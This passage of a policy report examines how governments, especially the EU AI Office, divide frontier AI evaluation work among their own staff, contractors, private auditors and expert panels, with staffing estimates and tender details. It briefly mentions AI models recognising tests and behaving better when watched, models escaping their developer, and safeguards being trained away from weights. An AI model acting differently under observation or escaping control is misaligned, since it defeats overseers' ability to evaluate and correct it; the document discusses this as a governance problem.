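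Contractors could still help with the peaks, but not if it takes weeks to vet them and teach them the institute's tests. When a major model is about to appear, its developer and several governments may also all want the same few evaluators in the same fortnight. PPP advisers have busy periods too, but cities sign their hospital contracts at different times. A regulator that wants help with peaks would have to pay to reserve contractors' time, which makes them more expensive.

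### Current knowledge

PPP advisers tend to know current terms better than officials do, but in frontier AI, officials may have the advantage. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that its staff get access to several companies' models before release, access that many contractors lack. An outside firm may know more about one subject, such as laboratory work, but it has not necessarily seen more models.

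Knowledge in this field also goes out of date for everyone. In October 2026 the British institute published technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models, as Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Testers increasingly worry that models recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. A contractor that was very good at building tests in 2024 may not know how to deal with this problem.

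Public bodies can also get recent experience by employing people for a few years at a time. Kratsios told the House committee that he wanted talented people to do "tours of duty" at CAISI, the American centre, which advertises posts that it can extend to four years. Such employees work under the centre's own managers, but many would come from AI companies and hope to return. This raises the same worries about loyalty as hiring a contractor that also works for those companies.

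### Outside credibility

Well-known advisers on public-private partnerships reassure bidders that a public body knows what it is doing. A government that assesses AI models has to convince a different audience, including ministers, the public and the company whose model it has criticised.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators the companies selected. This overlooks government testing, but it explains why people might want a check that the company doesn't control. A capable public body can provide that check with its own staff. Outside experts add the most when people also distrust the public body.

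In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the American centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the administration might change or suppress findings that AI companies disliked. An outside expert would help with this only if the contract allowed the expert to publish, because outside authorship would not make a report more convincing if the government owned it and kept it secret.

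The value of a second opinion also depends on what the outsider does. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between repeating a developer's tests and examining the model with different methods. Repeating a test can expose errors in how the first team ran it, or show that small changes in wording affect the score. But if the test measures the wrong thing, both teams may get the same misleading result. In the hospital assessment, a second team's findings would be more persuasive if it built its own practice network instead of reusing the first team's.

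### What makes AI testers harder to hire

A city that hires an engineering firm for a road can look at roads the firm has worked on. AI evaluators have much shorter records, and their results are hard to judge even afterwards. If a contractor reports that N5 is safe and no attack follows, the contractor may have been right, or the criminals may have used another model. Evaluators also have no compulsory professional standard, though several have adopted a voluntary one, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. A buyer can learn something from this about how evaluators work, but little about whether their findings are correct.

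The work is also hard to specify. A PPP lawyer starts from standard contracts, while an AI tester may discover halfway through that N5 has identified the practice network as a test. A contract for a fixed set of exercises would give the contractor no reason to start again. The regulator can leave the method open, but then it needs staff who can tell whether the contractor has chosen a good one. The British institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Safety techniques aren't the same as tests, but a regulator can hardly write detailed instructions for checking safeguards that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

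Some of the information is dangerous in itself. A test report might describe how to get round N5's safeguards, and a version of N5 without safeguards could help its testers with a real attack. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry one company's technical secrets to another. They believe measures such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements can control most of these risks. That is plausible, since other industries routinely use such measures, but each additional contractor still needs vetting and supervision.

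Finally, a regulator can't walk away from the company it assesses the way a city can walk away from a bidder. Northgate doesn't need the regulator's business, and nobody else can supply N5. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. The AI Office can overcome that power with legal orders, but an adviser's negotiating skill is less useful to it than to a city.

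### Can AI agents replace the contractors?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already do part of this work. The British institute's red team has automated many of its attacks on safeguards, and agents can write test software, run it repeatedly and sort the results. There is little direct evidence on how much this reduces the need for people.

Suppose the hospital assessment takes 100 staff days. Setting the threat model and threshold takes 20, building and running the tests takes 50, and comparing N5 with people and interpreting the results takes 30. If agents do four-fifths of the building and running, the total falls to 60 days. Staff then spend five-sixths of their time on threat modelling, comparison and interpretation, up from half. But because each test takes less staff time, the regulator may decide to run twice as many. If that doubles the staff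 time still needed for building and running tests, and the time for comparison and interpretation, the total returns to 100 days.

Agents could also mark results, but the results are difficult to check. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may make a serious mistake and still produce a correct booking, so a tester who looks only at the booking will miss the mistake. In the hospital test, N5 might succeed by exploiting a fault in the practice network that no real hospital has. An automatic marker would count this as a success unless someone had told it to look for such faults. A marker built on a similar model might also make the same mistakes as N5.

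Automation weakens the argument from uneven workload more than it weakens the other arguments for hiring advisers. In a busy fortnight, a regulator can rent more computing power much more easily than it can find and vet 12 engineers. AI agents can also run overnight, which allows more testing in a four-day window, provided the company lifts its usage limits.

Contractors who mainly run standard tests are therefore the most at risk of being replaced by AI models. A security specialist who has investigated real attacks on hospitals is harder to replace, because much of what happened in them never became public and no model could have learned it in training. Regulators may buy fewer days of outside help but pay more for each.

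## Which parts of an assessment should government do itself?

AI agents can take over much of the routine testing, but people still have to choose the tests, examine the model and judge the results. A government can give this work to its own staff, hire experts, or let AI companies hire evaluators and then check the evaluators' work. It can also use different options for different parts of an assessment. Stein and colleagues looked for a rule for choosing between these options by comparing who develops the method, collects the evidence and judges it in other risky industries.

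### Nine audit regimes

Stein and colleagues studied eight American audit regimes and the EU's rules for large online platforms. They scored each regime on conditions that might make a public auditor more suitable. They could rarely measure these conditions directly, so they used stand-ins. The five main ones were:

- Harm to outsiders: the likelihood and impact of the most relevant accident in Britain's National Risk Register.
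- Uncertainty about the risk: the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
- Cost of checking: how invasive the test is, from a review of the design to trials in real use.
- Sensitive information: how strictly the government restricts access to what the auditor sees.
- Market concentration: the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent.

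Stein and colleagues call the first four conditions together "criticality". For AI, they assumed that two companies each had 25 per cent of the market and four each had 12.5 per cent. This gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above the 1,000 points they count as high.

They also ranked the regimes by how much of the auditing public bodies do.

| What the auditor checks | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitive information | Market concentration | Public involvement (1 = most) |
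|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | 1 |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | 2 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | 6 |
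| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | 7 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 8 |
| Credit ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | 9 |

With high counted as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, the five scores average 2.6 for nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft, 2.0 for the next four regimes and 1.4 to 1.6 for the last three. Public bodies take part in all three steps of the audit in the top four regimes, but in the bottom four they help write the rules while private parties collect and judge the evidence. For example, new radio devices are checked by private auditors, whom the public body oversees.

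The pattern looks clear partly because of a doubtful score. For medical software and online platforms, Stein and colleagues chose accidents that have the same rating in the risk register, with limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent. They scored the harm as high for medical software and low for platforms, but both are low by their own cut-offs. With that correction, medical software has an average score of 1.6, the same as radio devices, yet public bodies do far more of its auditing. The ranking also treats aviation as a mostly public regime, even though Boeing's employees carried out many of the checks on the 737 MAX.

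A more basic problem is that Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. They assumed, following a theory from institutional economics, that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions. They accept that politics and history also shaped who does the auditing. The nine cases are a reasonable starting point because they describe how governments have divided the work, but they can't show that nuclear plants are safer because public inspectors check their computers.

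Stein and colleagues also gave each case an average score across seven conditions, including the rarity of the auditors' skills and the public's interest in the risk. Nuclear cybersecurity scored about 2.7 and power grids about 1.9. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the market develops, so the scores don't settle who should audit it. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could use the same method to argue for mostly private auditing.

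### A three-step rule for choosing the auditor

Stein and colleagues derive a rule from these cases for choosing an auditor. If an audit is critical, the auditor must be independent of the company, which means a public body or an expert appointed by one. If it isn't, the choice depends on how many audits there will be and which kind of auditor already has the staff, skills and access to do them, or could acquire these most efficiently.

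A public body can handle secret information and doesn't depend on the AI company for work, but it can't expand quickly. Outside experts hired by the government bring specialised skills, but tenders and security clearances take time. Evaluators hired by the company can expand with demand, but may be lenient in the hope of more work. The company's own staff know the model best, but they also have the most to gain if it passes.

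Suppose the regulator wants to know how well Northgate's N5 does on a benchmark of published multiple-choice questions about law and mathematics. The tester needs only black-box access, software marks the answers, and nobody could do much harm with the results. The experts Stein and colleagues consulted thought such a test would take one to three people one week. The test isn't critical and many firms could do it, so a private evaluator can run it, and the regulator can repeat it if the score looks odd.

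The rule leads to the opposite answer for a white-box test. Engineers might examine N5's internal workings to find out whether it could help with a biological weapon in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. They need access to the model's weights, which a thief could use to run a copy without safeguards. Their report might show others how to bring out the hidden ability. No standard method exists, so checking is slow and expensive, and a mistake could harm people who have never used N5. Because this test is critical on every count, the regulator should do it with its own staff or experts it has hired, even if a company-hired evaluator would be quicker.

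In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether Northgate has assessed its risks, who can stop a release and what staff should do in an emergency. Auditors in other industries do similar work, so the skills are fairly common, and most of the documents would do the public little harm if they leaked. The experts estimate that an audit would take a few people several weeks. A private auditor can do this too, provided that a public body sets the standard and can punish careless audits.

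Stein and colleagues recommend the same division in general. Public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks, perhaps in teams that include government-hired experts and senior people from the AI company. (A heading in their paper says "black-box", but the abstract and text make clear that they mean white-box.) Private auditors would do governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks. Public bodies would accredit these auditors and enforce quality standards.

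However, the danger of the subject and the secrecy of the material are better guides to what government should keep than the level of access. The 100 virology questions in the earlier N5 example need only black-box access, but a leak would spoil the test, and N5's best answers might be useful to an attacker. The regulator should keep that test to itself or its own contractor. A white-box study of why N5 makes grammatical mistakes would be much safer to hand over, as long as the weights stay on Northgate's computers.

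### How many people would this take?

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body would need hundreds of people to audit AI in an economy as large as America's. They reach this number mainly by scaling the staff of existing regulators. They estimate that aviation has 1,822 federal employees doing audit work and $63 billion in revenue, or 28.9 employees per billion dollars. They put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, so the same ratio gives about 720 people, which they widen to a range of 600 to 900.

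Even the starting number, the count of people who do audits, is a rough estimate. Stein and colleagues assumed that one office's 5,140 employees were split evenly among three areas of work, then counted four-fifths of one area. Scaling by revenue causes larger errors. The table applies the ratios from five of their cases to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue and, to show the effect of growth, to one four times as large.

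| Regime used for comparison | Audit staff per $1 billion of revenue | AI audit staff at $25 billion | AI audit staff at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 66.7 | 1,670 | 6,670 |
| Aircraft | 28.9 | 720 | 2,890 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 13.6 | 340 | 1,360 |
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 160 | 650 |
| Credit ratings | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |

At $25 billion, the estimate ranges from 5 to 1,670 people, depending on the industry chosen for comparison. Nuclear cybersecurity gives the highest estimate, even though only 36 officials work on it, because Stein and colleagues divide that number by the revenue of a tiny market, security products for American nuclear plants.

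Revenue is also a poor measure of how much assessment work there is. If Northgate doubles its subscribers, its revenue may double, but the regulator still has only one N5 to test. A new company might release a dangerous model before it has earned anything. Stein and colleagues themselves call the method simplistic and warn that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

Counting models is more sensible, and 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits also gave estimates of this kind. They thought that for a model with critical risks, a deep test of its abilities and tendencies would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and that judging all the results would take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

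For the 20 important models a year in the earlier example, the deep tests and the judging would take 260 to 2,400 months of work, or roughly 22 to 200 full-time staff. The experts gave the same range, 10 to 100 people for a month, for each of three other tasks: red teaming by specialists, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. If government did these too, it would need about 70 to 700 full-time staff in total.

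Government could therefore need hundreds of staff, but mainly if it does nearly everything itself or if the highest estimates are right. It may need far fewer if it follows the advice to concentrate on deep tests of critical risks. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, which was already within the estimated range for that narrower job. The experts also gave their estimates in early 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work of building and running tests.

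### The argument for mainly private auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting private auditors do most of the work, including deep tests that need secret information. Auditors would examine the whole company, not only its models, and update their findings as its systems change. The paper defines four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

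Part of their argument is that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that AI changes faster than public bodies usually adapt. But private auditors recruit from the same small group of people, and some governments have done better than this argument suggests. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, while a few projects with government institutes had tried deeper access.

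They also argue that one institution should not have too much power over AI. Governments will already write the rules, enforce them and use AI for national security. If they also do all the testing, they can more easily hide inconvenient results. This argument is stronger, especially given fears that political pressure could suppress the American centre's findings. But private auditors would help only if neither the government nor the AI company controlled what they published.

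Brundage and colleagues accept that a purely private system would be inadequate. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the work well but have an interest in who gets it.

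The new body would have to repeat some of the audits to find out whether they are any good. Suppose 5 per cent of a large number of audits are seriously wrong. If the body repeats 10 at random, the chance that at least one is seriously wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If it repeats 30, the chance is about 79 per cent. It then has to recognise the mistake, which in a white-box test requires someone who could have done the test. Private auditing can reduce the number of such people government needs, but government would still need some.

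### Private regulators under public licence

Some proposals would have private organisations write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments can't turn laws into technical requirements fast enough, and that if industry writes its own standards, unelected people make choices about values. They propose that government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

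An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that these regulators would compete on cost and method rather than on how well they serve the public, because each must meet the government's targets to keep its licence. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions, and win customers because this costs less than sending inspectors. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to develop such tools themselves. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy private regulators' services if governments adopted the idea for frontier AI.

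*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI companies once a year. A company that passed could not face a civil lawsuit over harm from customers' misuse of its models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

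Ball's case against a single government regulator is mostly about politics. AI companies would try to influence it, and so would doctors, lawyers, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. These workers might, for example, persuade it to require a licensed professional to check everything a model writes. Legislators might underfund it, as Ball thinks the US Congress has done to the bureau that controls exports of AI chips. Ball does not consider hiring a particular weakness of government, because the British and American institutes had recruited capable people.

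Companies might choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every company that body had certified. A careful company would therefore avoid such a body. But if one body had certified most of the leading AI companies, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. The companies would know that the commission might hesitate to do this, so the threat would discourage them less.

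The outcomes that matter most are also hard to measure. A government can compare private regulators on fraud within a year by counting fraudulent transactions each month, but it can't compare them this way on preventing engineered pandemics, because it hopes there will be none to count. If a private regulator oversees 20 models for a year without a disaster, this rules out only an annual risk above about 14 per cent per model, which is far too high to be reassuring. For such risks, government has to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much the same technical staff as supervising private auditors would.

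Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't suit every case. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that private governance can't do some things that government can. It seems reasonable to try a regulatory market for fraud by an AI company's customers, but not for biological weapons tests, because the results are secret and a failure might show up only once.

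Legislators have started to experiment with private verifiers anyway. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill similar to Ball's proposal failed.

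AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. It prefers compulsory insurance because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. But Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude harm from AI because the risk is new, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. Insurers that can't estimate the risk can't price it reliably, so they have no advantage over a regulator writing rules.

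### Building skill by doing the work

Government may have reason to do some work itself even if its officials aren't better at it than outsiders today. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Model Registries* that outsourcing the early work would delay and weaken government's own technical ability in AI. They propose a national database where companies would register their most capable models before release and describe how they trained and tested them. Government would run it with as little outside help as possible, so that its staff would learn about AI, share what they learned with policymakers, and build systems that government could reuse.

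Hadfield co-wrote both this proposal and *Regulatory Markets*. The two are compatible, because a government that licenses private regulators still needs to know which models exist and what they can do.

However, keeping a database is much easier than testing a model. Officials can learn to run a registry while companies fill it in, but if they spend two years learning to do white-box tests, dangerous models may appear in the meantime. McKernon and colleagues give reasons why outsourcing slows learning but don't measure by how much. Their claim still fits what happened to American road agencies, where losing experienced engineers raised costs and consultants were a poor substitute.

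Stein and colleagues describe a sequence that partly answers this objection. In aviation, medical products and several kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, then wrote more standard guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work. A government could do the same with AI tests, taking part in new and uncertain ones first and handing them over as they become routine. It can bring in contractors from the start, as long as its own engineers work beside them instead of only receiving the report.

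This sequence also has a danger, as the 737 MAX showed. A regulator that hands over a routine test may lose the people who would notice when the test is no longer routine. It could guard against this by still doing a few assessments itself from start to finish. With 20 important models a year, it might choose three, at least one at random, so that companies couldn't predict which models it would examine most closely.

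### Supervisors assigned to one company

An AI company may use its newest model for its own research for months before releasing it. During that time, an unsafe model could do damage inside the company or escape from it, so an assessment just before release may come too late. Some proposals would therefore assign a permanent team of officials to each leading AI company, a practice borrowed from bank supervision.

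In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Such supervisors read daily, weekly and monthly reports, meet the bank's managers regularly, and can ask for almost any document. They sometimes investigate one subject in depth. American nuclear inspectors keep offices at the plants they inspect. AI supervisors could do most of their work off-site, but white-box tests would be safer on the company's premises because the weights could stay there.

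A permanent team gets to know one company very well. It can notice when safety staff start leaving or when managers shorten a test to meet a release date, which a benchmark score wouldn't show. A company also finds it harder to prepare for questions it can't predict. Supervision on this scale is expensive, but there are only a few leading AI companies. Teams of the same size for five of them would need 75 to 100 people, regardless of the industry's revenue, plus more for specialised tests.

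The main risk is that supervisors come to see things as the company does. They talk to its staff every week, may admire them and may hope to work there for much higher pay. They also have wide discretion, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell when they are too lenient. Bank and nuclear regulators can limit this risk by rotating staff between companies at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and having other officials review their work. They can also examine the same question at several companies at once, which might reveal that one team has accepted an excuse that the others rejected.

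Even a very good team depends on the company for information. Twenty people can't read everything that thousands of employees write, so they mostly see summaries the company has prepared. Any other auditor has the same problem, but a permanent team has time to discover which summaries leave things out.

Continuous supervision would also change how government and private auditors divide the work. Bank supervisors spend much of their time judging how a bank manages its own risks. For an AI company, that work is largely the governance audit that Stein and colleagues would give to private firms. A regulator could still pay a private auditor to check documents and interview staff, but its own supervisors would already know the company well enough to tell the auditor where to look, and they would keep supervising the company after the audit ended. A government testing institute could supervise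 a company this way only with the company's consent.

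## How does the EU AI Office use contractors and independent experts?

The EU AI Office buys tests from contractors, takes advice from a panel of scientists, and can have outside experts examine a model on its behalf. It is also recruiting employees to do many of the same things.

### The power to evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two situations in which the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model. To check whether a company is complying with the Act, the Office must first ask for information, and it can test the model only if the answers are insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can test the model without asking first, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. In both situations it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need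 the Board's approval.

The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the company explains its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must then state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

These experts can't order the company to do anything, because only the Commission can make binding decisions. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million.

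The Office's powers date from 2 August 2026, and it first used them to send two sets of requests for information. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, Mondaq reports. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that the Office titled them "Simple request for information".

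### What access the Commission can demand

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 contains the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it governs.

The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission's testers can also inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it. For example, they might pause N5 halfway through a task, alter its notes and see whether it behaves differently.

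The Commission can also set a minimum speed and volume for the connection. Otherwise, a company could slow the connection, without refusing access, until testers had too few attempts to catch a rare ability. The regulation therefore forbids technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A company could reasonably object to handing over a model's weights for a test that only involves asking the model questions and reading its answers.

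The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as this is necessary to keep them confidential and reliable. A company that could read the questions might train its next model on them or change how the current one responds to the testers. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and they have good reason to want them when outsiders can access the weights. One possible compromise is to record who connects and how much data leaves, but not what the testers ask. The Office would then need an engineer to check that the company was recording nothing else.

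### How the Commission chooses its experts

The Commission can appoint experts from a standing list or its scientific panel. It can also use ordinary public procurement, which is better suited to hiring a firm with a team of testers.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. The expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

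Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security, which the Commission checks in advance. The EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy also applies to them and continues after their work ends.

The company under evaluation can object to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This demanding standard is probably sensible, because a company could otherwise delay the evaluation of a new model for months by objecting to one expert after another. The clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, which a company's lawyers may notice.

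The rules are stricter in one respect for a company's outside experts than for the Commission's. If a technical expert hired by a company to read the Commission's confidential file takes a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the expert and the company must tell the Commission. The regulation places no similar duty on the experts who carried out the Commission's evaluation, although a job offer could influence them at least as much.

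### What changed from the draft

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is the response from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute supported the broad access, the limits on logging and the power to issue urgent orders. The Commission kept all three, but made few of the changes the institute requested.

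| What the institute asked for in April | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Experts should declare their interests | They must make the same kind of declaration as members of the scientific panel |
| The Commission should have to dismiss an expert who is no longer independent | It may do so |
| From August 2028, ties to any AI company in the previous 12 months should disqualify an expert | The Commission considers such ties but can still appoint the expert |
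| Experts should not join an AI company for 12 months afterwards | No restriction |
| Urgent orders should explicitly cover models already on sale, and remain possible after proceedings open | Only before proceedings open, with no explicit mention of models already on sale |
| The identity of companies that complain about an AI developer should be confidential | No specific protection |
| The rules should explain when the Commission can impose periodic penalties | The regulation mentions these penalties but doesn't explain them |
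| The Commission should publish summaries of its evaluations | No duty to publish |
| Complex or risky models should get longer evaluations | No rule on length |
| Testers should get versions without safeguards as well as the public version | No explicit mention |

According to Uuk, the draft did not require experts to declare their interests, so the Commission added that requirement between March and July. Others may have asked for it too.

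The missing reference to versions without safeguards is less serious because the Commission can demand the same access as the company's employees, who can often use such versions. It can also demand the weights, and engineers who have the weights can usually train the safeguards away. The lack of a rule on length is also less serious because the Commission sets its own timetable.

The dispute about independence is harder to settle. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency won't use experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and that the EU's food safety agency asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years. But there are far more pharmacologists than people who can evaluate a frontier model. The institute accepted this and proposed allowing experts to come straight from AI companies until August 2028.

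The Commission gave itself discretion, with no end date, to appoint former employees of AI companies. Such appointments are useful today but may be less justified by 2032. The Commission doesn't have to publish the results of evaluations, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how well it uses this discretion.

### The €9 million tender

In 2025, before it could enforce the AI Act, the Commission invited bids for technical help worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It divided the work into six lots. The amounts below are the budgets from the call, and the contracts may be worth less.

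| Lot | Budget | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.80 million | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 2 | €2.00 million | Cyberattacks |
| 3 | €1.80 million | Loss of control over models that deceive people or act on their own |
| 4 | €1.20 million | Harmful manipulation of people |
| 5 | €1.20 million | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech |
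| 6 | €1.08 million | Software for testing AI agents |

The first five lots involve similar tasks, though their scope varies. As the European Commission describes them, the contractor first holds workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and which test results should cause alarm. It then develops new tests that only the Commission may use, adds suitable public tests, and writes a standard procedure and a report template. It also briefs the Office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques, and carries out red teaming or uplift studies at the Office's request.

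The contractor for the sixth lot supplies software, help with cloud computing and a method for running many kinds of test through one system. This should let the Office run the other contractors' tests itself. Without a common system, each of the five sets of tests might work only on the computers of the firm that wrote it.

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI helps to model threats, Nemesys Insights provides expertise on the weapons, and Equistamp builds the tests. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026).

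Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will also design a toolkit for checking compliance. Less is known about who won the other lots, but FAR.AI is a subcontractor doing red teaming for the work on manipulation.

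The consortia are a sensible way to get rare skills. FAR.AI's group combines virology, risk analysis and software engineering, and the Office would struggle to hire one good specialist in each. However, the budget buys little specialist time. If a specialist costs €1,000 a day, €1.8 million pays for 1,800 days over three years, which is three people working full time, spread over six organisations. The whole tender would pay for about 15 people, or fewer after the cost of software and computing.

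The specialists whom Stein and colleagues consulted thought a deep test would take 10 to 100 people one month. If they are right, the budget for the first lot would cover between one and ten such tests, with nothing left for workshops, new questions or briefings. The contractors can therefore give the Office methods and materials and help with a few difficult cases, but the Office will have to do most of the routine testing itself or find more money.

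The workshops may be the most influential part of the contracts. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that access to models isn't enough, because AI companies still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena wants a public classification of these choices that would require companies to disclose what they chose but not dictate the choice. The tender addresses the same problem differently, by giving the Office its own thresholds.

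But the contractors will help set those thresholds, then write the tests, and may run some of them. Accounting firms combined similar roles in British public-private partnerships. The Office takes part in the workshops, which helps if its staff can challenge a virologist's judgment about what score should cause alarm.

The regulation's independence criteria apply to experts whom the Commission appoints to carry out an evaluation, but don't cover people who only write the test questions. SecureBio, for example, has also tested OpenAI's Astra model under an agreement with OpenAI. If the Commission appointed SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would have to consider any contract between SecureBio and OpenAI from the previous 12 months. If SecureBio only wrote the questions, any restrictions would have to come from its contract with the Commission.

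In June 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were preparing to complain to the European Ombudsman about consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting of its code of practice for AI developers, according to Euronews (2025). The groups alleged that the firms had conflicts of interest.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel separately advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones to treat as posing systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 members when it invited applications, and it appoints them as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The AI Act requires members to have up-to-date expertise and to be independent of AI companies.

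The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office can then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

Contractors cannot issue alerts. FAR.AI's consortium can mention a worrying model in its regular briefing, but it does the work the Commission has ordered, and a firm that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to press an unwelcome point. Panel members can raise concerns that nobody asked about. An alert would also put the Office in an awkward position if the Office did not act and the model later caused harm.

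The panel's 60 scientists mostly have other jobs, so they can't build and maintain hundreds of tests. Contractors have to deliver work by a deadline, and the Commission can withhold payment if they don't. The panel is better suited to noticing problems and questioning methods. It has already done some of this by contributing questions to the Office's requests for information.

When the Commission appoints a panel member to carry out an evaluation, that member moves from giving an independent opinion to working on the Commission's behalf. If the evaluation goes badly, the panel may later have to advise on a method that one of its members used.

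### What the Office does with its own staff

Most of the Office's roughly 145 employees don't assess frontier models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and the promotion of AI, and only one is called AI Safety. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that this unit had 36 people in late July, while the Commission puts the number at more than 40. Both figures are more than twice the number of people the tender could pay for.

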